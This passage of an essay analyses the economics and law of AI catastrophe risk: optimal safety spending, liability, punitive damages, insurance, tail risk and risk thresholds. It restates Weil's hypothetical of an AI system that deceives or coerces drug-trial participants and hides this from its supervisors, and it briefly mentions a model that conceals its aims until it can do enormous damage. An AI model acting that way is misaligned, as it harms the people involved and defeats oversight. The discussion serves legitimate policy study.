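Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent, and φ and ξ are both 0.5. A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption, and future generations are given no weight.

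Society should keep spending on safety until one more dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would buy. This is a marginal test applied to a whole country. In the baseline, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, or about $4.4 trillion a year for the United States. Ten years of spending at that rate would total 1.58 years of GDP, remove two thirds of the removable risk, and lower the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

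| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
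| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better safety methods can raise or lower the best safety budget. Society should spend less on safety when the money does little to reduce risk, but also when it reduces risk so effectively that a small budget is enough.

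Jones also shows that society should spend nothing if ξ × T × W is less than 1, where T is the number of years available for spending and W is what people would pay to escape all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the first dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth.

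To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When the risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Economists have decades of wage data on the value of a life, but nobody has measured how much of the extinction risk would be eliminated by spending a year's GDP. The recommended budget depends heavily on this input. By Jones's rough calculation, society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP if 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by only 0.01 per cent. In the baseline, 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by about 0.28 per cent at the best budget. The model also puts no limit on how quickly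 researchers could use $4.4 trillion a year. It strongly supports spending far more than almost nothing, provided that the first dollars do some good, but doesn't strongly support any particular percentage.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a similarly large figure for the most society would pay for complete safety. It compares a future with dangerous AI to one in which society pays a fixed share of consumption every year and is certain to be safe. Even at the very low probabilities of doom that the paper associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption. Complete safety is not available, however, and Jones's figure is the best budget when money can remove only part of the risk.

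### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

Some advocates of spending more to prevent catastrophes appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that governments following this argument would have to place extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They show that agencies' usual methods already justify a good deal of spending.

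They consider a set of American programmes against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the programmes would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then runs as follows:

- With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9, so the programmes cut each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
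- Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

The programmes therefore pass comfortably, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The benefit is over 20 times the cost under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic: the Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points.

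AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total cost, and pandemic programmes for most of the rest. The calculation therefore doesn't support spending on the scale of Jones's baseline, but it does make $10 billion look easy to justify. On the cautious assumptions, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. But like Jones, Shulman and Thornley rely on their own judgment of how much the money would achieve.

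### A national budget and one developer's duty

These models estimate how much society should spend on safety, but not who should pay. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, more than five times the hypothetical developer's revenue, so no proportionality test could require one company to pay it all. Governments could raise part of it through taxes. Jones asks whether they should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research, which other developers could also use.

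A court or regulator could take the value of a life from these models, but not the share of GDP, and it would still need to know what each safeguard achieves. Suppose measure C, which costs $50 million a year, also reduced the chance of human extinction. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. C would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by more than 1 in 66 million, a difference that no test of a model could detect.

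A developer's own incentives are a separate problem, because it may be able to pay for only a fraction of the harm it causes.

### A developer that cannot pay

A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court awards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as though it cost $30,000, because they cannot lose more than that.

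The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x) × L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. Under strict liability, a company with assets y smaller than L minimises roughly x + p(x) × y, so it takes too little care.

Suppose a developer has the model from the invented example but only $1.5 billion in assets. Measure A costs $1 million and halves a 10 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion incident. Under strict liability, A saves this developer 5 in 10,000 of $1.5 billion, or $750,000. That is less than A costs, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, a developer that adopts A has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so A saves it 10 in 10,000 of $1.5 billion, or $1.5 million, which is more than A costs. Shavell proves more generally that negligence keeps poorer companies careful in some cases where strict liability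 does not.

The largest developers could pay for a $10 billion incident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little evidence that major AI companies are judgment-proof in the usual sense of having too few assets to pay the damages they owe. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, blames other distortions, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research whose benefits go partly to rivals.

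That finding depends on the size of the loss. If the incident would cost $100 trillion and the developer is worth $100 billion, the developer bears at most a thousandth of the harm. Under strict liability, it would still adopt A and B, which would save it $50 million and $20 million a year. It would not adopt C, which would cost it $50 million and save it only $10 million, even though C would spare the world $10 billion of expected loss.

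Extinction removes even that incentive, because nobody would be left to sue. The people who run the company have some reason to take care, since they would die too. But if 10,000 people worked there, they would make up only about one in 800,000 of the dead. Countries face a milder version of the same problem. Shulman and Thornley note that, on their cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the country gained, but would be worth buying if several countries shared the bill.

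### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil would charge developers for the risk of the worst disasters when something smaller goes wrong, because nobody can collect damages after the disasters themselves. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm.

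Ordinary damages would be $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss was $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that expected such awards would have reason to spend up to $1 billion to halve the risk.

Weil gives a general formula in a companion post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive award S is

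S = N × (Cₚ ÷ Cₜ) × (Eₚ ÷ Eₐ)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. Cₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and Cₜ is the total ordinary damages the system could be expected to cause. Eₚ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Eₐ is the average of this measure across all the injuries. If a precaution that halved the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, Eₚ is 1. If it would cut that risk by only 10 per cent, Eₚ is 0.2. Because of the last term, the largest awards go to injuries that resemble the catastrophe.

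The drug trial example charges the developer in full only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance was 1 in 10, a developer deciding whether to release the system would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct this by lowering Cₜ from $10 million to $1 million, which raises each award to $200 million. But the total would then be $20 billion, which many companies could not pay. Rarer near misses require larger awards, so they make the proposal more likely to exceed what a company can pay, the problem it was meant to avoid.

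Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if developers expect few such warnings. A model that concealed its aims until it could do enormous damage would produce none. Developers might also find it cheaper to prevent embarrassing small incidents than to reduce the risk of large ones. The E terms in the formula are meant to discourage this, but somebody would have to estimate them.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to allow awards many times the ordinary damages. In the drug trial, punitive damages would be 200 times the ordinary damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, and thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

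Weil suggests that expert evaluators could help juries by estimating the chance that a model was capable of each kind of catastrophe and the chance that it would have acted on that ability. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he argues that juries' estimates need only be roughly right, as long as they are not consistently too high or too low. He adds that regulators must estimate the same risks before any failure has provided evidence.

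The errors Viscusi found among mock jurors make it doubtful that juries would be unbiased, especially since Weil's scheme requires them to set hindsight aside when estimating what the developer should have known. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent would raise a $2 billion award to $20 billion.

Large awards for near misses also give companies a reason to hide those incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and conceal findings that could help prevent the next incident. There is already evidence of this in cyber insurance. Weil's proposal would therefore need a duty to report incidents, with penalties large enough to outweigh the incentive to avoid a $2 billion award.

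### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that rises with their models' dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release the model. The requirement would make developers start paying for the risk at release, even if their managers thought a disaster impossible. An insurer with its own money at stake would also examine the model beforehand.

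Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can see what the company does. In the invented example, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 million a year without measure A and $5 million with it. If the insurer can check that A is in place, the developer spends $1 million to save $5 million. If the insurer cannot check and charges the same premium either way, A saves the developer nothing. Shavell shows that when insurers cannot check, compulsory full cover can leave people less careful than if they had no insurance and only their own assets were at risk.

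An insurer could verify that a developer screens conversations for weapons requests. Verifying that training gave a model the aims its developer intended would be much harder, since even the developer may not know. Insurance is therefore likely to encourage security and filtering more than alignment effort.

The amount of insurance available is another limit. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to have a maximum of around $10 billion, although his paper assumed that insurers might cover up to $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, $10 billion pays for 1,000 deaths. That is the full cost of the hypothetical incident, but only one ten-thousandth of the cost of a $100 trillion one.

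Insurers may not want to sell this cover. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. If nobody sold the required cover, an insurance mandate would in effect ban any developer that could not insure itself. That might be right for a very dangerous model, but a legislature should choose it openly.

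Trout proposes a narrower mandate, under which a few major developers would insure against catastrophes through one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual they owned together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned. A single insurer could afford to study the risk closely and would not have to compete by lowering its standards. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommended combining compulsory insurance with strict but limited liability, as the nuclear industry does.

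In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap speeds compensation but does not limit the harm an accident can cause. Weil rejects it as a model for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A similar cap would relieve AI developers of liability for the disasters they have too little reason to prevent.

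A different proposal, in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes. Each would then gain from sharing safety methods with its rivals. Their combined assets would cover a larger disaster than one company's could, but far less than $100 trillion in damage.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that expanding liability would raise prices, so the many victims who already have health insurance would pay twice for the same protection. This objection is fair for ordinary injuries but matters less for catastrophes, which could bankrupt the victims' insurers as well.

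Shavell also considers direct regulation, which does not depend on what a company owns. A developer that may operate only after adopting measure C has to pay the $50 million whether it is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion, and whether or not a court would survive the disaster. But the regulator has to know that C is the right measure. And a developer that complies doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may release more dangerous models than it would if it had to bear the whole loss.

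## Whether cost-benefit tests undervalue rare catastrophes

A tail risk is a very unlikely outcome so harmful that it can account for most of the expected loss. The original table for measures A, B and C includes no tail risks. Suppose the hypothetical model also has a 10 in 10 million chance each year of causing a $100 trillion loss, and that C, but not A or B, would halve that chance.

| Event | Loss | Cut in yearly chance from C | Expected loss avoided |
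|---|---|---|---|
| Original incident | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | $100 trillion | 5 in 10 million | $50 million |
| Both | | | $51 million |

C costs $50 million a year. It failed the Hand formula by a factor of fifty before the catastrophe was counted, and now it just passes. Critics who say cost-benefit tests undervalue such risks make several different complaints, and only some of them count against weighing costs and benefits at all.

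### Leaving the tail out

The simplest complaint is that analysts omit catastrophes because they cannot estimate their probability. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found this habit among economists. Estimates of the probability of extreme warming rest on so little data that a conventional statistician could not distinguish them from zero, so analysts tend to cut off the end of the distribution. Weitzman thinks that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme outcome, the more it should worry anyone who dislikes risk.

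Omitting a risk amounts to estimating its probability at exactly zero, which is a strong assumption. The Hand formula can include a catastrophe's probability (P) and loss (L), so the omission is the analyst's error. But legal rules can encourage that error. A court might dismiss the catastrophe as far-fetched, as the House of Lords dismissed the risk in *Bolton v Stone*, and a verifier under the FRONTIER Act might decide that it was not "material".

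Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, suggests a way to check whether omitting rare events matters. City planners might write a building code only for earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year. They can then repeat the analysis for chances of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the safe distance from the fault hardly changes, they can stop. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, there is no best policy. The invented developer would credit C with $1 million if its analysis stopped at chances of 1 in 100,000, and with $51 million if it continued to 1 in 10 million.

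Analysts who include the tail may still disagree about how to combine estimates of it. Weitzman took 22 studies of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet. Each gave a level of warming that had a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, and he averaged these to get 7°C. Nordhaus objects that if the studies use independent evidence, they are more informative together than separately, so the combined range should be narrower. Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He thought the studies were mostly rival models, not repeated measurements of one thing, and said he would still find the numbers disturbing if the probability were 2 per cent instead of 5. A regulator that polled AI experts would face the same problem, because ten experts who had all read the same arguments would justify little more confidence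 than one.

### The dismal theorem

A more technical complaint is that the expected loss may not exist. Cost-benefit tests multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results, and Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions under which the total is infinite. The argument has four steps:

1. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less. Weitzman assumes that the value of an extra unit is c^(−α), where c is consumption and α measures aversion to risk. If α is 2, halving someone's consumption makes the next unit worth four times as much. As c approaches zero, this value rises without limit.
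2. The damage depends on a scale factor that nobody knows, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. People have to estimate it from a finite number of observations.
3. That uncertainty fattens the tail. If analysts knew the spread of a bell curve, the probability of extreme outcomes would fall faster than exponentially. Because they must estimate the spread from data, the right curve is one called Student's t, on which the probability falls much more slowly, as a power of the disaster's size.
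4. Measured on the same scale, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the expected value of an extra unit in the future is infinite, however many observations people have collected.

Weitzman does not take this result literally. Taken literally, it would mean that society should give up almost everything now for slightly more security later. He adds a minimum level of consumption, linked to what people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. The expected value is then finite, but it grows without limit as that payment grows.

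The amount society would give up to prevent a catastrophe depends heavily on the value assigned to civilisation. Suppose relative risk aversion, α, is 2 and society could remove a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. If Weitzman's parameter for the value of civilisation is 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption, society would give up about 83 per cent of its consumption. If the parameter is 100, roughly the usual figure for one person's life, society would give up 33 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports similarly extreme results for AI. When risk aversion is high, a planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

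### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His 2010 paper uses a simpler model to show why. Suppose that the probability of very low consumption is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if

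α ≥ 1 + k

A fat tail is therefore not enough. It has to be very fat, or people have to be very averse to risk.

Nordhaus looked for such tails in data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, measuring how far output per person fell over ten-year periods. It fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1 per cent. Estimates of k were about 4.2 for all these disasters and 2.4 for the very worst. If k is 3, the theorem holds only if α is at least 4, twice the value that Weitzman considers plausible.

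Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Finally, he points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they would not affect what society should do, however terrible they were.

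That last point is the most useful one for a marginal test, which needs only the difference a safeguard makes. C's benefit includes only the catastrophes it prevents. The historical evidence is less reassuring, because when a national economy collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid, and no historical record can include a disaster that killed everyone.

Weitzman replied that capping the loss removes the infinity but makes the result depend on the cap. The $100 trillion in the example is such a cap. At $10 trillion, C would avoid only $6 million of expected loss and fail. At $1,000 trillion, it would avoid $501 million and pass by a factor of ten. Weitzman still wanted economists to use cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extremes, respect any conclusion that held under all of them, and tell politicians when none did. On this view, the theorem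 is a reason not to trust one precise figure, and a developer should have to show how much its verdict on C depends on the cap it chose.

Weitzman and Nordhaus both thought the problem extended beyond climate change. Weitzman's list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus's included "robotic enslavement". Weitzman's intuition, though, was that climate change was the most worrying.

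### Losses that happen only once

An insurer can rely on averages because its good years pay for its bad ones, but no good years can make up for an extinction. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the money and a 40 per cent chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the gambler's average wealth by a fifth. After ten bets, the average is about six times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 99.4 per cent chance of being bankrupt.

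The example is a good argument against maximising average money but a weaker one against weighing costs and benefits, because an analyst can treat ruin as much worse than losing the same amount in separate small bets. The complaint is then about how large L should be. Keating makes a different objection, that trading lives for convenience is unfair to the people at risk, and raising L would not answer it.

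Ordinary cost-benefit analyses also tend to leave out the value of being able to change course. If a mistake is reversible, a company can go ahead, watch what happens and correct it. Critics of the dismal theorem suggested this approach to climate change, and Weitzman replied that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. About 70 per cent of what people add is still there after ten years, 35 per cent after a century and 20 per cent after a thousand years, so it could be too late to act by the time the warning signs were clear.

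A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but a company that has published the model's weights cannot recall the copies. A cost-benefit test should count this lost chance to correct a mistake against the second company, even if the two models are equally dangerous on the day of release. Precautions, including delay, can also cause irreversible losses, and a test that ignored them would be biased. Weitzman acknowledges that society could never recover money it had spent on clean energy it turned out not to need, and a patient may die while a useful medical model is awaiting approval.

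### When the wildest claim wins

Counting every tiny probability creates the opposite problem. Suppose somebody claims that a safeguard costing $10 billion a year would reduce the chance of losing a future worth $10²⁴ by 1 in a trillion. The expected benefit is $1 trillion, so under the Hand formula the developer must adopt the safeguard. No evidence could show that 1 in a trillion is too high. A rival could just as easily claim that the safeguard would raise the chance by the same amount, so the developer's budget would depend on who claimed the largest number.

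Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and it is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The person can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then that one for a slightly less reliable ticket with ten times as many years, and so on. Each swap seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of living beyond today.

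Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions. A reckless theory accepts all the swaps. A timid theory refuses one of them, and so gives up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Any other theory has to deny that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. *Summary*, Francis's account of the paper for general readers, gives milder, everyday examples of the first two mistakes. A reckless person borrows £20,000 from a loan shark on the strength of a lottery ticket, and a timid person stays at home without toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car.

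One response is to stop calculating when the results become absurd. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) treats decision theory as a tool that people can set aside in such cases, since they managed without it for most of history. That is sensible advice for an individual, but a regulator would still need to tell a developer when to set it aside.

Another proposal is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Its serious practical defect is that the result depends on how finely somebody divides the possibilities. If the threshold were 1 in 10 million, the invented catastrophe would count, since its chance is 1 in a million. But the developer could split it into a hundred scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 100 million, and ignore them all. The regulator could instead ignore outcomes only until their combined chance reached the threshold. It would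 then have to decide which outcomes to ignore first, and starting with the worst would remove the catastrophes first.

The threshold also means that a tiny difference in the estimated chance of the catastrophe can sharply change the value of C. If the chance were just above 1 in 10 million, the developer would credit C with about $11 million, because halving the chance would push it below the threshold, where it counts as zero. The credit would be only $1 million if the chance started just below the threshold. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* argues that ignoring very small probabilities, as this rule does, would not defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.

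Fanaticism is a real objection to balancing, because it arises even when the analyst has done the arithmetic correctly. But it applies to probabilities far smaller than those seriously discussed for AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours. Nobody calls those rules fanatical, and Jones's benchmark for the chance that AI kills everyone was much higher, at 1 per cent. A court could reasonably require some evidence of how a disaster might happen before multiplying its probability by its harm, which would exclude most invented claims without a numerical cut-off.

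### Posner's case for doing the calculation

Richard Posner, the judge who wanted negligence law to govern the leaking railway tank car, wrote a book on these problems, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). In a passage Weitzman quotes, he defines a catastrophe as an event of very low probability whose harm would be so great and sudden "as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. He says the probability is often unknown, which makes it hard to respond rationally. Posner proposed applying cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes instead of exempting them from it.

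He also proposed a method for cases where P is unknown. The analyst divides the cost of a precaution by the loss it would prevent to get the break-even probability, then asks whether the true probability is plausibly higher. C costs $50 million, and $1 million of that is recovered through lower expected losses from the ordinary incident. The other $49 million is worth spending if C lowers the yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss by at least 1 in about 2 million.

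A panel of experts could discuss that question more easily than it could produce an estimate from scratch. If nearly all of them thought the reduction was at least 1 in 10,000, the exact figure would not matter. If their answers ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the calculation would not settle whether to adopt C, but everyone would know what they disagreed about. The break-even figure also depends on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, C needs to reduce its chance by only 1 in 20 million.

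### Sunstein's conditions for ignoring the odds

Cass Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), accepts cost-benefit analysis for most decisions but thinks it is sometimes reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. He limits this to cases where people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst outcome is catastrophic compared with the alternatives, and avoiding it does not require giving up too much. He is wary of a general rule of precaution because precautions can also cause disasters.

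A rule based only on worst cases gives no reason to buy C, even though C seems to meet these conditions. Suppose that nobody can put a probability on the $100 trillion loss, which would be far worse than anything else in the example. C costs the developer 0.1 per cent of its revenue, but it only halves the chance of the catastrophe, so the worst case is just as bad with C as without it. Only withholding the model would remove that outcome, at a cost of perhaps $50 billion a year in lost benefits, and even that might fail if a more careless company took over the market.

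The principle therefore works best when an option completely removes a danger at modest cost. Withholding a model's weights might qualify if the main fear is that nobody could recall a dangerous copy, though someone could still steal the weights. Most safeguards only reduce a risk, so a regulator comparing them needs at least a rough idea of how much each one reduces it.

### Fixed limits on risk

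A legislature could instead set the highest acceptable probability for each size of loss, as HSE did for accidents at major industrial sites. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI call such a limit a risk threshold. Most developers use capability thresholds, which require more safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a beginner make a biological weapon.

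The case for risk thresholds is that they concern harm directly. A model's abilities are only a rough guide to the damage it will do, which also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Fixing the limit in advance stops a company from deciding that whatever risk its model turns out to pose is acceptable. The limit can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that safety money goes where it does the most good. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers have a reason to invent cheaper ones.

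The main objection is that there are few past AI incidents from which to estimate the risk. A company could exploit the uncertainty to produce an estimate just below the limit. Regulators could make this harder by asking separate outside experts to estimate how likely each step leading to a disaster is, so that none of them could see which answer would let the company proceed.

Other industries also have no agreed limit that AI could adopt. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The strictest limit was for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, and one of the loosest was for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain. Shipping regulators tried to derive a limit from benefits, using airlines' revenue to work out how much benefit justifies a death. That method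 would work poorly for AI because a company's revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. American regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A combined limit prevents a developer from dividing a catastrophe into a hundred scenarios that each look harmless. The regulator must also specify the baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now measure added risk but use different baselines. If the baseline is always the previous model, ten successive models that each add a risk of 1 in a million will raise the total by 1 in 100,000, though none of them exceeds a limit of 2 in a million.

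Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates are still too unreliable for risk thresholds alone to decide whether a company may release a model. They would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one consideration among several. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments and companies adopt thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety to allow for error. If the limit for the invented catastrophe were 1 in a million and the margin tenfold, the developer's estimate would have to be 1 in 10 million or less. C lowers the chance only to 5 in 10 million, so the developer would need a better safeguard or have to stop.

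Progress towards numerical risk thresholds has been slow. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), developers' thresholds remain largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. One developer argued in its framework that the science of AI risk assessment was still developing. Stelling and colleagues replied that the company would operate with some tolerance for risk anyway, so it should state that tolerance.

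Fixed limits still require balancing, because whoever sets the figure has to consider the benefits of AI, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty about both. But with a fixed limit, a public body can do this openly, before a particular company has billions of dollars at stake.

### Risks on nobody's list

All these remedies rest on the assumption that somebody has thought of the catastrophe. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued that developers make the same assumption in their safety policies without defending it. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, but the views in it are their own. They reviewed the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by March 2025.

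Their argument starts by contrasting AI with most engineering. Bridge builders know that a collapse cannot kill a billion people, but frontier developers cannot put a similar limit on the harm their models might do. Yet their policies mostly have staff list the dangers they can foresee, test for those, and add safeguards when a test gives a warning. Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield with a plan only for the mines one can detect. None of the five policies stated how much risk would remain after all safeguards. Nor did any provide for estimating the chance that a test had missed a dangerous ability, although a model's failure on a test does not show that it lacks the ability.

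Collman and colleagues take their clearest example from Anthropic's policy. The company promised to make a compelling case that none of the dangers it had not tested for posed a substantial risk. In the same document, Anthropic described highly persuasive models as a potential danger that it did not yet understand well enough to include in its commitments. Collman and colleagues argue that a risk should not be counted as small because it is poorly understood.

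The incident on the invented developer's list has an expected cost of $10 million a year. If everything missing from the list added up to a 1 in a million chance of a $100 trillion loss, its expected cost would be $100 million, ten times as much. A policy could cover 99.9 per cent of the probability of an incident and still leave out most of the expected harm.

Some of the criticism was too sweeping. OpenAI's policy did promise to keep looking for unknown kinds of catastrophe, though Collman and colleagues object that finding dangers as they emerge may be too late. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they reviewed. Any number assigned to unknown dangers would also be a guess, and a developer has an incentive to guess low. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish the guess anyway, with their reasoning, so that outsiders can challenge it. One way to constrain the guess would be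 to count how often models have already done something dangerous that nobody had listed as a risk.

They accept weighing risks against benefits but object to how developers do it. They want a whole-activity test, in which a company estimates the total risk of its work and halts if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. Taking unknown dangers seriously would also change which safeguards pass a marginal test. A filter for questions about nerve gas protects against one known danger. Secure containment, close monitoring and the ability to shut a model down quickly could also help against dangers that nobody has imagined, so a developer that counts only the known incidents they would prevent will invest too little in them.
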